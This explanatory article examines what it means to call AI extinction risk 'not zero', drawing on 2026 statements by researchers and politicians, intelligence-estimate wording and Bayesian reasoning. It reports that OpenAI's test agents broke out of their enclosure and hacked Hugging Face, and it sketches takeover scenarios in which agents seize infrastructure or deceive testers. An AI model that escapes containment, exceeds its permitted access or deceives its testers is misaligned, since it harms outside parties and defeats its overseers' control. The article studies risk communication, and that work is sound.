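# Describing AI risk as non-zero, without a number, in policy debates

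## How AI risk came to be described as "not zero"

A non-zero claim is a statement that an event's probability is above zero, without an estimate of how high it is. In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), officials, executives and researchers make such claims mostly about the gravest outcomes, especially human extinction caused by AI. In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at the laboratory Google DeepMind, said of the odds of extinction, "It's not zero," and that anything beyond that is "just me guessing" (Royle 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer signed a statement*, in *Fortune*). She also said it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, and she was as wary of cheerful forecasts, such as Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036, as of grim ones.

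Her chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had used the phrase earlier, in an interview with the podcast *Hard Fork* that a blogger quoted in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis called it "nonsense" to put a probability on AI doom, but added that the risk was "non-zero" and worth careful research. His reason was different from Ibrahim's. He took the disagreement about the danger between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as a sign that nobody knows.

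Ibrahim and Hassabis had both signed the best-known public warning about AI risk, which also contains no number. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared that concern. The statement addresses how much effort the danger deserves, not how probable it is. The heading of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) blurred the two by putting the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War". People with very different private estimates of that probability could sign the statement, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind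 all did. Leaders from Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, did not.

### The warnings of September 2026

A numerical estimate of AI risk reached a far larger public on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon wrote on the social network X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. The Indian Express quoted his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

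Coxon was talking about a period that ends in about four years, and Hubinger about one that ends in ten. A summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* combined the two and gave a chance of more than 10% "this decade". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, kept the ten-year period but left out the number, telling readers of the news site Axios that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity. So a non-zero claim can also come about when a journalist replaces a speaker's figure with a phrase.

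Paul Christiano described the risk in words rather than figures that same week. Christiano helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots, later ran safety work at the US government's AI testing centre, and had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit the day before. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, quotes him as saying there was now "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was also describing a different event from Hubinger's, since losing control of AI is not the same as everyone dying, though he thought most people might die as a result.

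At the other end, Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for *Fortune* in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* and reported that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The better-known phrase from the headline, "zero concerns", refers in the article to a recent run of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Being unworried about extinction also does not mean giving it a probability of zero. Scribner noted that, when the question was about odds, LeCun said that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", a comparison that leaves some room above zero.

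Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, responded to the warnings at once with calls for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, pushed his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. The Republican leaders of the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and one senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

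On 10 September, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any," according to Mason (2026), in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. His worry was that the United States might lose its lead over China. In the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026), an industry source described a divided administration, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the more concerned. On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Those who wanted action repeated the warning and Trump rejected it entirely, with little argument over whether 10% was too high or too low.

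### Probability, ignorance and harm

An insurer who puts the chance of a fire in a certain kind of house at 0.3% a year is reporting a long-run frequency. About three in a thousand such houses burn each year. The insurer estimates this probability from a set of past cases, called a reference class. Human extinction through AI has no reference class. Christiano (2026) made the same point in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of three public lectures. He spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, then added that there was no quantitative model to consult and no set of comparable cases, so any number would express "someone's subjective opinion".

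A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. In betting terms, someone whose subjective probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3 should consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Two people can hold different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake, since they may know different things or weigh the same things differently. The informal term p(doom) means a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

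Some people who say that nobody can measure the risk still estimate it. In the same passage of his lecture, Christiano guessed that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", though he hoped the real chance was much lower because they would take more care. Hinton also gave an estimate on the BBC, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He thought a 10% chance was "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1% a "very foolish" assumption, but said that nobody really knew how to give a sensible figure. Ibrahim would presumably agree that nobody knows how. She and Hinton disagree about whether a gut feeling is worth stating as a number, but perhaps much less about the quality of the evidence.

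The remarks also differ in form. "Coin flip" suggests a point estimate (a single number) of 50%. Hinton has elsewhere given a range, 10% to 20%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" sets a minimum but no maximum, so it could mean 11% or 90%. "Meaningful risk" and "high risk" are verbal probabilities, which describe likelihood in words, so the listener has to supply the number.

Two sources of uncertainty lie behind all of these forms. Uncertainty about the roll of a fair die is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness, and studying the die for longer will not reduce it. Uncertainty about a medical test result is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance. The patient either has the illness or does not, and the result will reduce the uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic. For example, research could at least partly settle whether present training methods produce systems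 that would try to seize power. But the outcome also depends, as Christiano said, on what people do, which makes the forecasts hard to judge afterwards. If governments and companies heed a warning, the probability of disaster falls, and the absence of a disaster will not show that the warning was wrong.

It also matters which harm a speaker means. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of human extinction. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent, comparably bad loss of humanity's prospects. In an essay that September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a catastrophic risk in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the whole internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. Christiano's takeover counts as existential even if people survive it, because he defines it as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens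 on Earth and no human can stop them. Politicians conflated the two kinds of risk. The Indian Express reported that Senator Ted Cruz responded to a warning about extinction by pointing to legislation on "catastrophic risks". A law adequate for catastrophic risks might do little about existential ones.

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 dollars has an expected loss of 10 dollars. If extinction would kill about 8 billion people, not counting those who would have been born later, the expected loss is 800 million lives at a probability of 10% and 8,000 at one in a million. "Not zero" describes both probabilities. The expected loss is a kind of average rather than a prediction, since in this scenario either everyone dies or no one does. It is useful for comparing one danger with another or with the price of a precaution.

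### Disagreement about the mechanism

Experts disagree about how AI would cause human extinction, and some disagree about whether the idea makes sense at all. This makes the threat more deeply contested than an asteroid strike. Two astronomers may dispute whether an asteroid has a 1% or a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, but they agree about what a collision is and how it would do damage, and better observations of the orbit will bring their estimates together.

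The case for worry, as the Los Angeles Times sets it out, starts with companies and governments handing more and more decisions to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents pursue the goals that people give them, sometimes by dangerous or illegal means. A far more capable agent might hack, design biological weapons or seize infrastructure, and might try to get rid of people as a step towards some other goal. Optimists answer that developers test and monitor these systems, and that earlier alarms, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, came to little because people fixed the problems as they appeared. They add that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world. Hinton rejects this last point. He told the BBC that an AI would not have to act in the physical world at all, since it could cause "complete chaos just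 by talking to people". Much depends on who is right, and no past case settles the question.

Recent events have not settled the dispute either. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their enclosed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the enclosures were "leaky and horribly designed". In Christiano's view, the episode unfolded much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The break-in shows that agents will exceed their permitted limits to finish a task, but it gives no direct evidence on the disputed question of whether more capable agents would acquire those two missing traits.

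The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a position between these readings. It sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but holds that software can do terrible damage without volition. It asks for the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the figures before anyone relies on a percentage. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, has a more basic objection. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term, though he would not call it absurd. On that view, a dispute between 1% and 10% is about the odds of an event that nobody has properly described.

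The proposals before Congress that September ranged from a new committee, which would cost little, to a ban on superintelligence, which might cost a great deal. Supporters had a few subjective probabilities and several phrases describing the risk, but no agreed account of how the disaster would happen, and opponents could not prove that it wouldn't. Policymakers had to decide how to respond to a risk that nobody could measure and few would call impossible.

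## What a non-zero claim asserts and what it leaves open

A person who says that the risk of an AI disaster is "not zero" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the disaster is logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. This test excludes married bachelors but very little else. A stronger claim is that the evidence does not rule out the disaster. Evidence can rule out things that are logically possible, as when someone looks into an empty fridge and sees that it contains no milk. The strongest claim is that the disaster is likely enough that somebody should spend money or give something up to prevent it. Whether that is true depends on how probable the disaster is, how much harm it would do, and what people would have to spend or give up as a precaution. Calling the risk non-zero does not indicate how large the probability is.

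When Ibrahim and Hassabis called the risk non-zero, Ibrahim also recommended talking about it and Hassabis recommended researching it. Talk and research take few resources, so a small probability may be enough to justify them. But the listener has to infer that the speaker thinks the probability is high enough to justify the recommendation, and may infer much more than the speaker meant.

People often infer from the mention of a risk that it is more than a bare possibility. A pilot who announced that the engines might fail would be saying something true of every flight, but would terrify the passengers because pilots don't normally mention it. *This Better Be Interesting*, a study of how listeners interpret speech, attributes this kind of effect to listeners' expectation that someone who chooses to speak has something informative to say. Weak words such as "can" seem to have a similar effect.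 The title of Teigen and Filkukova (2013), *Can > Will*, describes predictions of what can happen as "extreme, but believed to be probable". Filkukova and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* reports five later experiments in which participants estimated how often products such as cosmetics and drugs had the effects that a seller mentioned. Participants gave higher estimates for harmful side effects that "can" happen than for the intended benefits. Side effects occur in some users and not others, whereas extinction would happen once or never, so the size of the effect of the wording may not carry over to AI, though its direction probably does. A listener who hears a company executive say that AI could kill everyone has some reason to think that the executive considers it more than a logical possibility.

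### "Possible" in intelligence reports

American intelligence analysts had the same difficulty during the Cold War. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the CIA's main forecasts, discovered that its members attached very different odds to the phrase "serious possibility" in a report on Yugoslavia. His 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* proposed reserving the word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could judge.

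Kent's example was a race with ten horses. Any of them could win, even one with three legs, but the odds against that one are overwhelming. An analyst who knows about the missing leg and says only that the horse may win is withholding useful information. But an analyst assessing the intentions of a secretive government may have no evidence that favours one set of odds over another. In that case, Kent wanted the report to say only that the event was possible, so that readers would make contingency plans. He reserved this for important events, because readers who met too many trivial "possibles" would stop noticing them. He also banned adjectives, because phrases like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" hint at odds that the analyst has not worked out. Christiano's "meaningful risk" would presumably have fallen under the same ban.

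Kent wrote in a footnote that scientists and statisticians sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability", and he liked that definition. He conceded that in everyday speech the word can also mean a low probability, somewhere below 20%, 30% or 40%. "Not zero" has the same ambiguity. Some people hear it as a warning and others as reassurance that the chance is tiny, but neither reading follows from the phrase.

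Kent did not want analysts to use the unadorned "possible" to avoid hard questions. He thought that impossible estimates were rare and difficult ones common, and that analysts too often dodged the difficult ones with vague phrases. His superiors would not accept "impossible to estimate" anyway, and would ask what the analysts were paid for. By his standard, a non-zero claim about AI is proper only if the speaker has no view about the odds. Christiano had a view, the coin flip. Ibrahim may also have one that she prefers not to present as knowledge.

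A colleague, Abbot Smith, returned to the problem five years later in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969). He wrote that calling an event "possible" expresses no judgment of its probability, but mentioning it at all implies a judgment that it is worth bearing in mind. Such statements are hard to grade, because the analyst is not wrong if the event doesn't happen, and may deserve no credit for being right if it does, since so many things are possible. Before the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, intelligence papers had described an invasion as possible without calling it likely. Smith concluded that the government knew the invasions might occur but had no assurance that they would.

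Smith's saddest example was the report of 19 September 1962 on whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. The report discussed the possibility at length but never called it improbable. Robert Kennedy nevertheless remembered it as advising the president "without reservation" that Cuba would not become a strategic base. Smith admitted that the text as a whole gave that impression. He thought it was probably meant to say that the deployment was unlikely but would be so grave that the government should prepare for it. Saying so would have given readers separate judgments about likelihood and about what to do. Instead, they inferred the odds from the general tone, and the advice to prepare did not reach them.

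### Cromwell's rule

The best reason for refusing to give AI disaster a probability of exactly zero comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let T stand for "the threat is real" and E for a piece of evidence. Then:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / [P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is the prior, the probability a person gave to the threat before seeing the evidence, and P(E | T) is the probability of the evidence if the threat is real. Suppose the prior is 0.001, and the evidence had a 50% chance of turning up if the threat is real and a 1% chance if it is not. The numerator is then 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, and the denominator is 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01049. The revised probability is 0.0005 / 0.01049, or about 4.8%. A second, independent piece of evidence that is also 50 times likelier if the threat is real than if it is not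 raises the probability to about 71%.

If the prior is zero, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is zero, and so is the posterior, however strong the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the ban on such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), Lindley called a prior of zero "unreasonably rigid" and suggested adding the rule to the axioms of the subject. He imagined someone who is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones is as random as the tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, this person still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. This is consistent with the laws of probability, but the person has stopped learning from the evidence. Lindley exempted logic and mathematics, where a long enough calculation can establish,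 for example, the millionth digit of pi. He also noted that two scientists who disagree can often settle the matter by experiment, unless one of them rules out with certainty what the other considers possible.

Cromwell's rule does not help anyone choose among non-zero priors. Someone who starts at one in a billion and sees the same two pieces of evidence reaches about one in 400,000, while the person who started at one in a thousand reached 71%. Lindley wanted to leave a small probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese.

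The rule also doesn't settle how strong a piece of evidence is. Two news reports about the same incident are not independent, so the second should add little. People also disagree about how much more likely an event would be if the threat were real. LeCun blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on badly designed enclosures. If he is right, such an episode was about equally likely whether or not future agents would try to seize power, so hearing of it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability that they would.

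### Mistakes in an argument for safety

Scientists sometimes calculate that a disaster is impossible or almost impossible. That still leaves the chance that they have made a mistake, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examined in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. In the paper's example, a report puts this at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is flawed and catastrophe occurs is therefore one in a million. Adding the probability that the argument is sound and catastrophe still occurs makes the total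 slightly higher, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had concluded that catastrophe was impossible, making P(X | A) zero, the total would still be one in a million.

Scientific arguments may be flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would have to retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which some people feared might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. An influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing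 an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it estimated.

The argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers could exist only in places that had survived, so survival proves less than it seems to. A flaw in an argument for safety does not show that the machine is dangerous, and after correcting for this one, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

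Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a flaw could just as well mean that the report overstated the danger. They accept this in general, but when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument puts the probability of doom at 99%, but has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong. The formula then gives 50%. The second objection is that some chance of error always remains, so no safety case could be good enough. They reply that independent arguments reduce that chance. A 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) offered three arguments, arranged so that each would still hold if the one before it failed.

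Nobody knows P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, setting this term at one half gives a total risk of about one in 2,000, while setting it at one in a billion leaves the report's figure almost unchanged. Ord and colleagues admit that there is very little basis for choosing a value, so they work backwards from an acceptable loss. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the LHC, a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, then the chance of disaster if it is wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, though a defender of the collider could reply that nobody had given an argument for a higher one.

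*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to an estimate the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave in a talk, that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC is below 10^-40. A figure that small is much more likely to rest on a mistaken theory than to be slightly off.

This works well against anyone who claims that an AI catastrophe is impossible, but it does much less to help someone choose between 1% and 10%. Ord and colleagues observe that correcting for a possible flaw in the argument behind an estimate matters when the estimate is tiny, but might otherwise only change 10% to 10.001%. A change that small assumes the argument is probably sound, which is easier to believe in physics than in predictions about what future AI systems will try to do. When the argument is quite likely to be wrong, most of the total probability can come from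 the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong, which nobody knows.

### The charge of emptiness

Critics object that a non-zero claim conveys almost no information. Cromwell's rule and the argument from error both count against assigning zero probability to an AI catastrophe, but they apply equally to aliens landing in Ohio next Tuesday. Calling both risks non-zero therefore gives no reason to treat them differently.

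The philosopher David Thorstad makes a version of this charge in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He criticizes defenders of longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the distant future. When critics call their claims about AI or other dangers implausible and poorly supported, some longtermists reply that even a 1% chance would justify their priorities. Thorstad objects that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, as philosophers have long done in reply to Pascal's wager. He invents one in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and gives it a probability below 10^-100. He argues that countless predictions about the far future are incompatible with one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. He concludes that anyone who gives a striking prediction more than a trivial probability needs to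 argue for it.

Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticised, replied that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the scenarios that longtermists worry about. He also said that his 1% was only an illustration, meant to show that a high-stakes scenario can't be dismissed just because it is unlikely. The two agree that scenarios have to be compared by how plausible each one is, and "not zero" leaves that out.

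Ord and colleagues offer one way to tell silly cases from serious ones. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but there is no known way it would, and refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. For AI there are at least proposed mechanisms, such as agents that seize infrastructure in pursuit of some other goal. Sceptics dispute those mechanisms, but they do not usually suggest that stopping AI would be equally likely to kill everyone.

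Defenders of non-zero claims can also say that the claims are meant only to answer people who dismiss a danger outright and to justify further research. The first half of this defence is sound, but fewer people dismiss the danger outright than one might expect. Trump's use of the word "hoax" comes close. LeCun, the best-known sceptic among researchers, accepted that doom has some probability, so a non-zero claim doesn't contradict his view. The second half is stronger. Research may be worth funding even when the probability of harm is low, if it has a fair chance of changing what people believe. Developers can run tests on AI systems, whereas for some other non-zero risks it is hard to think of an experiment that would be informative.

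*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) goes further and argues that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that should cause concern. It considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed it could cause a big enough disaster, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Hubinger may be able to give that reply because he gave a figure, but someone who has said only "not zero" cannot.

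### Saying more without an estimate

A speaker who is unwilling to give a probability can still describe a risk in other ways, such as by comparing it with another risk. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, point out that different users need different amounts of precision. An insurer needs an accurate figure, but a policymaker deciding which of two catastrophes to work on first may only need to know which is more probable. This is an ordinal judgment, which ranks the risks without measuring how much their probabilities differ.

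LeCun made an ordinal comparison when he ranked AI doom well below nuclear war, which is only as informative as the listener's knowledge of nuclear risk. Rowe and Beard quote one estimate for an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia that runs from 0.001% to 7% a year. The ranking alone therefore does not settle whether either risk is worth the money. AI risk might still deserve a large budget if it is a lot less likely than 7% a year, but might not if it is a lot less likely than 0.001%.

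A speaker can also give an upper or lower bound, which takes a number but not a best guess. Rowe and Beard suggest that if groups with different views can agree on a bound, even an extreme one, they may be able to agree on how important a risk is without settling its probability. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound. If a precaution is worth taking at a 10% risk, people who accept his bound can support it without knowing the exact figure. They still need to know why the number was given. Rowe and Beard warn that people can easily misapply a figure produced to raise awareness or justify research when they later use it to divide up a budget.

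A time limit also makes a claim more useful. In his warning about a swarm of AI agents, Amodei wrote that the takeover could happen within six to 12 months, so governments can see how long they have to prepare. According to Smith, intelligence analysts judged in March 1953 that a Soviet test of a thermonuclear device was possible by mid-1955, and added that it would be unsafe to assume that the Soviet Union would not have a workable weapon by then. They gave no odds, but American defence planners could see that they should not count on the Soviet Union lacking the weapon by that date. The test took place in August 1953.

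Christiano's 50/50 estimate was conditional, which gives policymakers something to act on, in this case the speed and care of development. But nobody can check the forecast if the condition is never met, and Smith complained that many intelligence forecasts had this problem.

Perhaps the most useful addition is what evidence would change the speaker's mind. Lindley suggested that scientists who disagree should look for an observation that one theory makes much more probable than the other, and agree on those probabilities beforehand. Suppose a worried researcher and a sceptical one chose the two traits Christiano found missing in the Hugging Face break-in, seeing humans as obstacles and wanting complete control. Suppose they also agreed that these traits would be much more likely to appear in tests of more capable agents if the threat were real. Finding the traits would then raise both researchers'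 estimates of the probability that the threat is real. For the test to be fair, repeated searches that found nothing would have to lower both estimates.

### The atmosphere in 1942 and the burden of proof

In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere, and at first they could not rule it out. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked out whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, and found that they could not. Three years later the project went ahead with Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 essay from Homeland Security News Wire, presents the scientists' response to the possibility as a model for the debate about AI.

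The physicists had turned an alarming possibility into a comparison between two rates they could calculate. The probability of disaster was still not exactly zero, because they might have made a mistake. Weapons designers made a serious one before the Castle Bravo test of 1954. As Ord and colleagues recount, they predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman. Still, by 1945 the people deciding about Trinity had an argument that other physicists could check line by line, and they judged it good enough.

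Nobody has found the two rates to compare for AI. Researchers can measure how often an agent breaks out of an enclosure or deceives its testers, but they disagree on how these measurements bear on the chance of a takeover. Homeland Security News Wire argues that the discipline of 1942 carries over regardless of the technology. The willingness to investigate surely does, but it is less clear that an investigation of AI would end, as the 1942 one did, with an answer both sides accept.

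So it matters who bears the burden of proof in the meantime. The essay puts it on those who give the warning, on the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and adds that the severity of an outcome "tells us little about its probability". Thorstad takes a similar position. Chappell objects that neither side can treat its own starting assumptions as the default and leave all the arguing to the other. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues put the burden on those who wanted to run the collider, since leaving it off would avoid the risk.

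*Big Bang, Low Bar* uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had warned against the launch but had no large statistical trials to support them. The paper argues that in such cases we have to rely on rough expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a decision. This is right, but it does not automatically favour either side. Postponing a shuttle launch by a few days does little harm, whereas stopping AI research for years could do a great deal, including the loss of any medical or other benefits it would have brought.

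It seems reasonable for the burden of proof to grow with what a person proposes. The claim that the risk is not zero is enough to justify asking questions and funding some research. A ban on superintelligence needs a case that the danger is large enough to justify the ban, and a decision to build superintelligence needs a case that the danger is small enough to accept. In 1942, the scientists who asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere could also do the calculation. Today, the companies that build the most capable models hold much of the evidence about what those models can do, and until they share it, outsiders will struggle to show that the danger is either large or negligible.

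## How people interpret probability words

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean something considerably lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between, so they had disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not.

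It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether its members had really agreed about the others. He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart of words and numbers. Their first version had 11 phrases, but they soon decided that the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions. The second had five:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
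| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The chart has gaps, such as the one between 12% and 20%, and it works badly for small probabilities of terrible things. An analyst who followed it would write that an event with a 10% chance will "almost certainly not" happen, but few people would describe a 10% chance of human extinction that way. Kent noticed a milder form of the problem, writing in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a writer who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound much more negative than intended.

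Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer on such matters could convey only a general impression. Kent admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the words. He gave up trying to print the chart in every estimate.

### What analysts and officials understood

Wark measured the disagreement with a survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which came out directly after Kent's essay. He sent a questionnaire to intelligence offices and a simpler version to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and received answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a probability, usually in steps of 10 points. Wark's main test of agreement was whether at least 70% of the answers fell within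 10 points of the most common one.

Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. Among the analysts, 99% put "almost certainly" within 10 points of 90%, and 80% put "unlikely" within 10 points of 20%. "Possibly" failed, with only 53% of analysts and 51% of policy officers within 10 points of its most common value, 50%. "Serious possibility", the phrase from the Yugoslavia estimate, did slightly worse among the analysts, whose answers clustered around two values.

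The 50% figure for "possibly" is hard to interpret because, when people marked a range of probabilities, Wark recorded the midpoint. Wark would therefore have recorded 50% both for an analyst who agreed with Kent that "possible" could cover anything from 10% to 90% and for one who thought the word meant even odds.

Wark reported that policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than analysts, but the differences were small. The most common answer for "highly likely" was 80% in the policy offices and 90% among analysts, and for many expressions the two groups gave the same answer. For "serious possibility", policy officers gave the higher figure, 70% compared with 60% for analysts, so the State Department's low reading of the phrase in 1951 was not typical of how officials understood it later. Wark acknowledged that he ran the survey informally and that supervisors' attitudes or discussion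 within an office could have influenced some of the answers.

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) brought together 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The average reading of most expressions varied only modestly between studies. This result is compatible with Kent's, because averages can agree even when individuals disagree. If half of a committee reads a phrase as 20% and the other half as 80%, the average is 50%, and another committee with the same split will have the same average.

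"Possible" was an exception even in the averages, because it meant distinctly different things to different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, reports that people's interpretations of "possible" range from 17% to 89%. Listeners probably disagree similarly about "not zero", though none of these studies tested the phrase.

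Mosteller and Youtz also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the probability scale. If "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means about 10%, and reaching one in a million would take about 18 repetitions of "very". The average reading of "impossible" was 1%. A few high answers could have produced that average, but it suggests that everyday vocabulary has almost no words for probabilities below 1%, where many of the disagreements about AI risk lie.

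### Adding the numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a key that matches phrases to probabilities. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret the phrases that way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them reworded, and asked what probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest they could have meant.

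One group saw only the IPCC's probability words, while another could also check a key to their numerical meanings at any time. Only 3% of people without the key gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those with it. People's best estimates were also too close to the middle of the scale, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Two further groups saw the numbers beside the words in each sentence, and their answers were closer to what the IPCC intended.

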